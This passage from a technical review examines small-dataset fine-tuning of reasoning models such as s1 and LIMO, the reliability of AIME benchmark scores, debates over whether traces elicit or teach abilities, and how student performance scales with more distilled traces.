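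The team collected several solutions to each problem from R1 and two other reasoning models and scored every trace for quality. Length counted for 30% of the score, tentative words such as "perhaps" for 25%, connecting words such as "therefore" for 25%, and checking words such as "verify" for 20%. The team then ranked the best traces from each problem and kept the top 800 as the dataset.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO, February | LIMO, July | o1-preview |
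|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 44.6% |
| MATH-500 | 79.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| GPQA | 48.0% | 66.7% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 45.3% | 66.8% | 67.6% | 52.1% |
| CHMath (Chinese school competition) | 27.3% | 75.4% | 84.2% | 50.0% |
| Minerva (undergraduate science) | 41.2% | 44.9% | 52.2% | 47.1% |

The improvement extends to problems in Chinese and to science questions, although the training set contains only mathematics. It depends on both the kind of training text and the base model. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions lowered its AIME 2024 score to 6.5%, and an older Qwen model fine-tuned on the LIMO data scored only 9.2%.

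Ye and colleagues tested both parts of their selection. To test trace quality, they took 500 questions with several correct solutions each, sorted the solutions into five levels by score and trained a model on each level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 fell with each lower level. All the solutions were correct, so something about how they were written must have mattered. It's harder to say what, because the score rewards length and counts words without checking whether the reasoning makes sense. The solutions also came from different models, so a high level may partly reflect a better teacher model.

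To test the effect of question difficulty, they used R1 to solve 500 easy MATH problems, 500 harder MATH problems and 500 past AIME problems, then trained a student on each set. Changing only the problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to 51.5% with the best set. Training on past AIME problems gives a student an advantage on AIME, so that result alone can't separate difficulty from familiarity. But the AIME-trained student also scored 91.2% on MATH-500 without training on any MATH problems, which suggests that training on hard problems also improves performance on easier ones.

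Two slightly earlier projects, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos, had each used about 17,000 examples. Sky-T1 was trained on traces from the Qwen team's QwQ-32B-Preview, and Bespoke-Stratos on traces from R1. Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 and Bespoke-Stratos scored 63.3%, according to figures collected by Muennighoff and colleagues. s1.1 was also trained on R1 traces, and it came within two problems of Bespoke-Stratos's score with about a seventeenth as many examples.

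### How much of the gap they closed

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. Measured from each paper's own baseline for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1 with budget forcing closed 56% of the gap to R1, the first version of LIMO 64%, and the revised version 74%. LIMO's apparent lead over s1 is hard to interpret because the papers report different baselines for the same model on the same 30 problems. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues ran the model once with sampling randomness turned off and measured 26.7%. For LIMO, Ye and colleagues averaged four randomly sampled attempts and measured 16.5%.

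| Student | AIME 2024 | Gain recovered from 26.7% | Gain recovered from 16.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0% | 44% | 53% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7% | 56% | 64% |
| LIMO, February | 57.1% | 57% | 64% |
| LIMO, July | 63.3% | 69% | 74% |

Under either baseline, s1 with budget forcing and the first LIMO are practically tied. LIMO's apparent eight-point advantage came almost entirely from its lower starting point.

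s1 learned from Gemini, not R1. Muennighoff and colleagues typed the 30 problems into Gemini's web page by hand, and it scored 60.0%. s1 recovered 90% of the gap to that score, so most of its shortfall relative to R1 was one Gemini shared. The share of the gap to R1 that s1 recovered also varied by subject. It was 68% on MATH-500 but only 47% on GPQA Diamond.

### Do the scores hold up?

All of these percentages are based on 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has an even chance of solving each problem, the number it solves in a single run has a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.7 problems, which is 9 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces this to about 3 points.

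Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores changed significantly between runs even with the randomness switched off. Details such as how many questions the hardware processes at once cause tiny numerical differences, so two traces can be identical for thousands of tokens, then differ in one and end in different answers. Their tables list DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled student at 72.6% on AIME 2024 in one place and 58.3% in another.

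In February 2025 another team tested several of the models with the same tool. Open Thoughts' *OpenThinker-32B* gives the results, and Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* describes the settings: AIME scores averaged over five runs, the same degree of randomness for every model, and no budget forcing.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024, own developers | AIME 2024, re-test | GPQA Diamond, re-test | LiveCodeBench, re-test |
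|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 36.0% | 50.5% | 40.9% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 64.7% | 60.1% | 65.5% |
| LIMO, February | 817 | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.1% | 60.0% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 114,000 | – | 66.0% | 61.6% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 76.7% | 57.6% | 71.2% |

The original s1 lost 14 points on AIME 2024. Starting from its own paper's baseline, its recovered gain against R1 drops to 18%. s1.1 went up by 8 points, and its recovered gain comes to 72%. LIMO's AIME score held, but its GPQA score was almost nine points below the one its developers had reported. The finding that a thousand traces can take a 32-billion-parameter model most of the way to R1 on AIME therefore survives for the students that learned from R1 and similar models, and doesn't survive for the original s1. (These recovered gains are rough, because the re-test didn't include the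 untrained Qwen model.)

The re-test also undercuts one of LIMO's main comparisons. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 114,000 R1 traces published by Open Thoughts and got 50.2% on AIME 2024, well below LIMO's score. Open Thoughts fine-tuned the same model on the same traces and got 66.0%, well above LIMO's score. Both groups had a model to promote, but both could have reported their results honestly if their training settings differed. The conflicting results leave little support for the claim that 800 good examples beat 114,000.

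Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did the most thorough check, in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, but it covers only smaller models. They ran nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random sampling. AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points, as they did when the temperature, which controls how random the output is, was changed. One model's average differed by as much as 8 points between computing clusters with identical settings. The 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another. They recommend at least ten seeds for a test as small as AIME. Of the 21 models whose test settings they list, eight had AIME scores based on five runs or fewer.

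It then re-tested published models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds for AIME. The gains from fine-tuning on traces held up:

| 7B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% | 38.7% |
| s1.1 (1,000 traces) | 19.0% | 21.0% | 80.8% | 48.2% |
| Bespoke-Stratos (17,000 traces) | 20.3% | 18.0% | 84.7% | 51.9% |

Scores on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across seeds for both the untrained model and s1.1, so each ten-run average is uncertain by about one point, and sampling luck can't explain a rise of 6.7. The larger rise on AIME 2025 is also evidence against the student having merely memorised older problems. But the effect is far smaller than in the 32-billion-parameter models. The small s1.1 closed only 10% of the gap to R1 on AIME 2024. Claims that a thousand examples reproduce much of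 a reasoning model's performance apply to students that were already large and strong.

Reinforcement learning fared worse in the same re-test. Several groups had applied it to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and announced improvements, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust gains across benchmarks for only one of the resulting models, DeepScaleR. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but its gains in the re-test were not statistically significant. These were small academic runs on models that had already learned from R1's traces, so they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning at the scale DeepSeek used. They do suggest that copying traces was the more dependable way to improve a small model for a group with a modest budget in early 2025.

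### Small datasets in 2026

By 2026, the best models scored close to 100% on AIME, so scores of 57% or 63% were only of historical interest. Developers had also moved from fine-tuning alone to combining it with reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Work on tiny datasets had shifted in the same direction. Thinking Machines Lab's one-problem experiment used far fewer questions than s1, but its student model made thousands of attempts and learned from the teacher's scores on them.

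## Whether a few examples reveal an ability or teach one

Fine-tuning on about a thousand reasoning traces raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's AIME 2024 score by 20 to 40 points. If the traces only elicited an ability the model already had, anyone with a good base model can turn it into a reasoning model with a few hundred examples. But if the traces taught the model something it lacked, a developer needs a teacher model that has that ability, and probably more traces for harder material.

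### The elicitation argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining already gave the model the knowledge and the individual steps that the problems require.
2. The traces supply only a manner of working, such as checking results and backtracking out of dead ends.
3. So the number of examples needed does not grow with the difficulty of the task.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that the same manner of working serves for easy and hard problems alike.

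The idea began with chat assistants. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while later tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for that tuning. LIMA's developers paired 1,000 varied prompts with responses in one consistent, helpful style.

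Ye and colleagues extended this from style to reasoning. Their LIMO hypothesis is that when pretraining has covered a field thoroughly, a few well-constructed demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning in it by serving as "cognitive templates" for using what the model learned in pretraining. The model must also have room to write out long working before it answers, a condition LIMA didn't need. Ye and colleagues even suggest that "any sophisticated reasoning capability, no matter how complex" might be activated this way. They see reinforcement learning as a compute-intensive search for traces that a person who understood reasoning could construct directly, although LIMO's own traces came largely from R1 and similar models.

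Both hypotheses use "knowledge" and "capability" loosely, which makes them hard to refute. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a measurable version:

complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training data or a set of changes to the parameters. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks which would need a very long program on their own need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. The largest, Olmo 3 32B, reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358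 bits, about the size of a short paragraph.

Under the new definition, a task can be simple at a score of 70% and complex at 95%. This answers critics who objected that adaptation can't be superficial because scores keep rising with more fine-tuning data. The definition also shows why "only a thousand examples" is a misleading description. A thousand traces of 10,000 tokens each contain ten million tokens. Even compressed to one bit per token, they would take up more than a megabyte, over two thousand times as much as the program that worked for GSM8K, so they could teach more than a change of style.

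### What the base model brings

Ye and colleagues tested the first premise by fine-tuning two Qwen models on the same 817 traces. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct have the same architecture and number of parameters, but the newer model had better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. The older model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and the newer one scored 57.1%. Their scores on MATH-500 were 60.4% and 94.8%.

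The base model matters a lot, but that doesn't show that the ability was latent. A student who knows algebra can learn calculus faster without already knowing any calculus. The comparison also omits the older model's score before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the traces helped it.

The software company Red Hat tried the LIMO data on smaller models and described the results in *Granite, LIMO, and small LLM reasoning* (February 2025). Neither its own Granite model nor a small Llama model improved much, but Microsoft's Phi-4 improved significantly, so the company concluded that the method is "very model-dependent". This report of a failed replication is informal and gives no scores for these runs, but it agrees with what more careful work found.

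In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models on 17,000 R1 traces. Seven improved noticeably, but Llama-3.1-8B gained little on OlympiadBench. They also measured the models' pass@k before fine-tuning, with up to 128 attempts at each problem. A fine-tuned model succeeded in one attempt about as often as its original version did in 2 to 16. Before fine-tuning, Llama solved less than 10% of the problems in eight attempts. Fine-tuning thus helped most where the base model already found the answer now and then, as we would expect if the examples reveal an ability rather than teach one.

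A model that scores low before training may still have an ability that training can bring out. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took copies of the open model OLMo 2 7B from different points in its pretraining and gave each the same reinforcement learning on computer-generated word problems. Two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. A copy from early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, gained 0.4 points on average. One from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points. Mao and colleagues use "reachability" to mean what further training can attain from a given starting point. They found a similar order among the copies with fine-tuning, so the pattern isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

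### Memory of the tests

Some of what looks like latent ability in Qwen models may be memorization of the benchmark. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of the text of each benchmark problem and asked them to continue it. The table shows the share of problems for which each model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
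|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. The model came out in September 2024, after AIME 2024 and before AIME 2025, which fits the pattern in the table. s1 and LIMO started from a larger model in the same family, which Wu and colleagues didn't test. Its percentages may differ, but its gains on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 are weaker evidence of latent reasoning than they seem. Recall can't explain all of the gains, however, because s1.1 scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, which took place after its base model's release.

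The contamination question became pressing when researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves even if reinforcement learning rewards its attempts at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, so the gain must have come from something already in the model. Wu and colleagues think this was mostly memorised problems. When they repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic expressions, correct rewards gave steady gains but random ones gave no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesises that training with random rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

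Others disagree. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the reported contamination concerns test sets such as MATH-500. It attributes the gains to the strength of the model, since random rewards fall on wrong answers less often when the model is more accurate. Mao and colleagues used random rewards to improve OLMo on generated problems that can't have been in its pretraining data. In one experiment they replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

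Training on gibberish seems unlikely to have taught OLMo arithmetic, so this is a very clear case of elicitation. But the effect was erratic across twelve copies of OLMo from the last stage of its training. Random rewards changed the average score by between −11.8 and +26.8 points, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. The problems were also grade-school arithmetic, and Mao and colleagues allow that the model may simply have learned to produce its answers more reliably. As of October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* describes the explanation of the random-reward results as an open question.

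### What the traces add

To test the second premise, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in different ways, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. Some changes affected the content of the steps, and others how the steps fit together. The averages below cover four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average | AIME 2024 |
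|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.2% | 16.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% | 33.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5% | 10.0% |

(The paper prints 56.7% as the untrained model's average, but the four scores behind it average 54.2%.)

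Training on traces with wrong answers preserved about three quarters of the gain, and training on shuffled traces about a sixth. Li and colleagues conclude that the logical structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. Updating fewer than 5% of the parameters also worked about as well as updating all of them. Earlier research had found that such partial updates work poorly when a model has to learn new knowledge, so this too suggests that the model was learning a pattern of reasoning. Removing words like "wait" had little effect, which weakens the case for LIMO's later method of selecting traces partly by counting such words.

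The experiment's contrast between wrong answers and shuffled steps is less decisive than it looks. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may still contain pages of sound mathematics, and a trace with scrambled digits still shows which theorem to try. Shuffling also teaches a bad habit. Over 92% of the responses from one student trained on shuffled traces opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The low score after shuffling therefore doesn't prove that the content was worthless. Structure is also part of the mathematics, since knowing which step should follow which in a geometry proof is a large part of knowing geometry.

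*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) isolates a model's way of working more cleanly by using a task that needs almost no knowledge. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the game with identical reinforcement learning. Both started out poor, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

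Qwen's attempts already contained four behaviours that Llama's mostly lacked: verifying results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that displayed these behaviours, it matched Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. It did just as well when every example solution was wrong. Examples of placeholder text of the same length didn't help, so length alone didn't explain the improvement.

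This supports the view that traces supply a manner of working, but Llama had to be taught it. Pretraining could also teach it. When the researchers continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, selected and rewritten to preserve the same behaviours, Llama again matched Qwen. Text without those behaviours helped little. A base model that seems to need only a few examples may therefore have learned the habits earlier from similar text. Results on Countdown can't show how much these habits would help on AIME problems, which also require some knowledge of number theory.

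### What many attempts reveal

Pass@k can help distinguish revealing an ability from teaching one. Suppose a model solves one problem in 3% of its attempts and another in 0.01%. With 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first but has only a 2.5% chance of solving the second. Training that makes the first solution more frequent raises pass@1 but barely changes pass@256. If training instead raises the second problem's success rate to 10%, pass@256 also rises, because the model can now solve a problem it rarely solved even in 256 attempts.

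In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models before and after reinforcement learning, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the working on the hardest problems that the base models had solved. On GSM8K, they found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised in the models they studied, mostly increased the frequency of solutions that the base models could already produce.

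Yue and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the distilled model that DeepSeek had made by training it on R1's traces. The distilled model scored higher at every number of attempts. If R1's traces had only made the base model's own solutions more frequent, the base model should have caught up given enough attempts, as it did with the models trained by reinforcement learning. The traces seem to have taught the distilled model to solve problems that the base model couldn't solve in any practical number of attempts.

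That result counts against the strong form of the LIMO hypothesis, but it comes from a single student model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 traces, so it doesn't show what a thousand traces can do. Pass@k also doesn't sharply separate latent abilities from new ones. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts almost any ability would count as latent.

### Replies and later work

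Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to find out what in the traces was responsible. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt each of 7,500 training problems 256 times and discarded those it never solved. For the rest, they collected up to four correct traces per problem from QwQ-32B and fine-tuned the model on them. This was meant to pass on the teacher's way of reasoning without any knowledge the student lacked. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but when both models were allowed many attempts per problem, the student's advantage disappeared, and with still more attempts it solved fewer problems than the base model. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, by contrast, solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model. Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 didn't raise its score.

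Kim and colleagues infer that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. On this view, which would reconcile much of the evidence, learning a way of working makes a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve, and new knowledge lets it solve others. But their two students differed in more than knowledge, since DeepSeek's had learned from a different teacher and from over 25 times as many traces. The filter also doesn't guarantee that the traces contained nothing new, because a problem the student can sometimes solve may still come with a solution by a method it has never used.

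Another of their experiments is hard to explain if fine-tuning only elicits an ability the model already has. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead used correct answers from a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 74.2%. The reinforcement learning had used no teacher, yet it produced solutions that were better to learn from than any the researchers got by filtering the base model's output. Those solutions weren't noticeably longer and didn't use words like "wait" noticeably more often, so these visible habits of reasoning models don't explain why they were better.

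*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) gives the most direct evidence on students trained on about a thousand traces. It sorts the AIME 2024 problems by difficulty and finds that models fine-tuned on a thousand R1 traces can, given several attempts, solve as many of them as R1 does. They are much less reliable on a single attempt because they go wrong during long explorations and calculations. They failed on the hardest problems. If hard problems needed no more examples than easy ones, a thousand traces should have been enough for these too, unless the base model lacked the knowledge. Students trained on far more traces did improve on hard problems.

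Later work has also made the contrast between reinforcement learning, as eliciting existing abilities, and distillation, as teaching new ones, less clear. Wu and colleagues found that training with correct rewards took Qwen beyond its base model's limit on arithmetic problems they had generated. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which longer, carefully controlled training widened the range of problems a model could solve, and argues that choosing problems near the edge of the model's ability can do the same. Yue and colleagues had limited their own conclusion to the methods of the time. If a model can gain new abilities through practice, the base model's pass@256 measures what it can do now, not the most it can learn to do.

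### A model that has never seen mathematics

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on s1's thousand traces. The model writes fluent English and can follow a legal argument, but its pretraining data covered everything except mathematics.

Such a model would almost certainly fail the AIME. It might well learn to say that it will check its result and then try another approach, but it would have no way to check. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested something close to this with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 whose parameters were random. The best score they could get from it on GSM8K was 1.1%, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. The random model had never seen English either, so OLMo 2 after 34 billion tokens of pretraining may be a closer match, and it gained next to nothing from further training.

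Part of the reason is that traces written for olympiad problems use concepts such as logarithms without the explanations a textbook gives. The length of the traces alone doesn't account for it, because ten million tokens is as much text as dozens of textbooks, and people learn school mathematics from less.

The failure wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides expect it. Those who think the traces reveal an ability would say the student had none, and those who think they teach one would say it lacked the prerequisites. A smaller omission would be more informative. Suppose the base model has learned all of school mathematics except modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, and fifty of the thousand traces use it. If the student then solves new remainder problems more often than a copy trained without those fifty, the traces have taught it something. If it improves everywhere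 else but still fails on remainders, they have only shown it how to use what it already knew.

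## How performance grows from a thousand traces to millions

Small students keep improving well past the first thousand traces. A 7-billion-parameter model gained about 17 points on AIME 2024 with each tenfold increase in traces, and its score was still rising at 1.2 million. This suggests that traces do more than bring out what small students already know, because gains from that alone should stop after the first thousand or so. Students with 32 billion parameters get most of their gain from the first thousand traces and improve slowly after that.

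### What a data scaling curve measures

A data scaling curve plots a student's score against the number of traces it trained on. Researchers usually put the number of traces on a logarithmic axis, because a tenfold increase is a more natural step than a fixed number of extra traces. The slope is then

gain per tenfold = (later score − earlier score) / log₁₀(later size / earlier size)

A student model that scores 40% after training on 1,000 traces and 60% after 100,000 gains an average of 10 points for each tenfold increase in data.

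The slope measures the effect of adding data only if the student, the teacher and the mix of questions stay the same. Open Thoughts, a project that builds public datasets of reasoning traces, has released four generations of 7-billion-parameter models. They scored 14.3%, 29.3%, 60.7% and 69.0% on AIME 2024 after training on 17,000, 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples. These scores don't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the project also changed its questions over the four generations and its teacher for the last model. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 100,000 examples from the newest dataset. It scored 54.3%, 25 points more than the model trained on 114,000 older examples.

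The number of training passes is harder to hold fixed. If two datasets each get five passes, the larger one also gets more parameter updates and compute. If the number of updates stays the same, the student trains on each trace in the larger dataset fewer times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of updates the same. Each run below trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model for 51,200 updates.

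| Traces | Passes | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.7% | 22.3% | 11.5% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 33.3% | 29.2% | 20.2% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 42.3% | 39.2% | 34.0% |

Much of the difference comes from learning to end a response, so it would be misleading to read this as a data scaling curve in which more data does harm. Models that had seen each trace once finished only 24% of their responses within the 30,000-token limit, while models that had made 32 passes finished about 89%. An unfinished response has no answer to mark, so a model can score below the 25% it would get on GPQA by guessing.

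When the number of passes stays the same, more data helps again. With 16 passes over traces from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, going from 400 traces to 1,600 raised the average score from 26.1% to 35.5%. With traces from a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, the same increase raised it only from 20.6% to 20.8%, so a weak teacher alone can remove most of the gain from more data. The best number of passes also varies. A smaller student, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 8 passes and had lost more than half its score by 128. Kopiczko and colleagues updated the model after each trace and left out traces longer than 10,000 tokens, so their best settings may not suit other training runs.

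### The OpenThoughts pipeline

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out what makes a good dataset of traces. In each one, they changed a single stage of their pipeline, built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. They kept the best option for each stage before moving on to the next.

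1. **Sources.** They compared 27 sources of code questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science, some written by people and some by models. The best code source gave an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst.
2. **Mixing.** Questions from the two best code sources gave 41.3%, and questions from the best sixteen gave 36.4%. One or two good sources were also enough in the other subjects.
3. **Question filtering.** For code, they kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept those to which a model wrote the longest answers. In mathematics and code this gained 4 to 6 points over a random selection.
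4. **Answers per question.** They removed duplicate questions in mathematics and science, then asked the teacher for 16 separate answers to each question that remained.
5. **Answer checking.** They tried several ways to remove bad answers and adopted none.
6. **Teacher.** They replaced R1 with QwQ-32B, a weaker model on several of the benchmarks that turned out to be a better teacher.

The decision against checking answers is surprising, because earlier versions of the dataset had relied on such checks. To test each filter fairly, the researchers generated 63,200 answers, applied the filter and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. In mathematics, training on answers that a GPT model had verified gave an average score of 40.0%, while training on randomly chosen answers gave 41.6%. Training on all 63,200 gave 41.9%. Some filters helped a little in code and science, but none clearly beat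 keeping every answer.

Wrong answers also did little harm in Li and colleagues' experiments with damaged traces. Checking tends to discard the hardest problems, since those are the ones the teacher gets wrong. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest this may explain why a student trained only on traces with wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, while one trained only on correct traces scored 37.3%. But the effect of checking may depend on the student's size. On the older dataset of 114,000 examples, checking lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1% to 64.5%.

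The final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 code and 100,000 science examples. Each question has 16 answers, so there are only about 75,000 questions.

### Reading the curve

Guha and colleagues trained students on larger and larger samples of this dataset. The table gives the students' scores at three sample sizes for which the paper reports exact numbers, and the gain per tenfold increase in data, calculated from those scores.

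| Benchmark | Untrained | 12,000 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | Gain per tenfold, 12,000 to 100,000 | Gain per tenfold, 100,000 to 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 34.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% | 22.0 | 13.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | – | 41.0% | 53.3% | – | 11.4 |
| AMC 2023 (an easier competition) | 53.0% | – | 86.8% | 93.5% | – | 6.2 |
| MATH-500 | 70.8% | 84.0% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 5.4 | 0.9 |
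| GPQA Diamond | 24.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 | 36.2% | 40.7% | 43.7% | 64.5% | 3.3 | 19.3 |

On AIME 2024, the student gains 35 points between 12,000 and 1.2 million examples, an average of 17.5 for each tenfold increase, though the gains are slowing. Its MATH-500 score is nearly flat beyond 100,000 examples, where it already solves 89% of the problems. A developer who tested only on MATH-500 would stop collecting traces there and miss another 12 to 15 points on AIME. More data didn't help on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of specialist knowledge, where the model scored 12.7% before training on the traces and 10.2% after training on the full set.

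The individual slopes are approximate. The researchers found dips and jumps in their curves that variation between repeated training and test runs on the same data did not fully explain, and the late leap on LiveCodeBench may be one of these jumps. Their standard settings use five passes over the data at all three sizes, but larger batches and a higher learning rate for the two bigger datasets. The 12,000 examples were also selected to include only complete traces. The untrained model's 24.6% on GPQA Diamond is about what guessing would give, so some of the first 21 points it gained may come from learning to give an answer in the expected form.

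The student trained on all 1.2 million examples is OpenThinker3-7B. DeepSeek's model of the same size, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had learned from 800,000 examples.

| Benchmark | OpenThinker3-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 38.0% |
| HMMT 2025 (a harder school competition) | 42.7% | 25.0% |
| MATH-500 | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.7% | 33.2% |
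| LiveCodeBench, 2024–25 | 51.7% | 34.5% |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 55.3% | 42.9% |

AIME 2025, HMMT and the newer LiveCodeBench problems are good tests of the recipe because the researchers chose it without looking at them. The GPQA gap is less reliable, since DeepSeek's own paper reports 49.1% for its model. Having more examples explains little of the lead. At the slope in the previous table, 1.5 times as many examples should add about 2.4 points on AIME 2024, but the actual difference is 17.7. The rest must come from better questions, a different teacher, a different starting model or the training settings.

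### More questions or more answers

A developer can enlarge a dataset by adding new questions or by having the teacher model solve existing ones again. New questions cover more kinds of problems, while repeated answers give the student model several ways to solve the same problem. Repeated answers are also easier to get, because good hard questions are scarce and the teacher can always generate another trace.

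When Guha and colleagues held the total at 31,600 examples, the number of answers per question hardly mattered. In science, with exact duplicates removed in both cases, 16 answers per question gave an average of 36.2% and one answer gave 35.0%. In mathematics, four answers per question did best and 16 came second. The researchers chose 16 because it let them grow the dataset further.

Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) got a somewhat different result with larger datasets in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They built seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, all with traces from R1, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each until its accuracy stopped improving. The first four datasets had one trace per question. From the third to the fourth, adding 16,000 mathematics questions raised accuracy by about 4 points on AIME 2024 and 2 on AIME 2025. The largest dataset had roughly the same questions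 as the one before it but nearly twice as many traces for each, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

To compare the two kinds of growth, they fitted the equation

average accuracy = a · log₂(questions) + b · log₂(traces per question) + c

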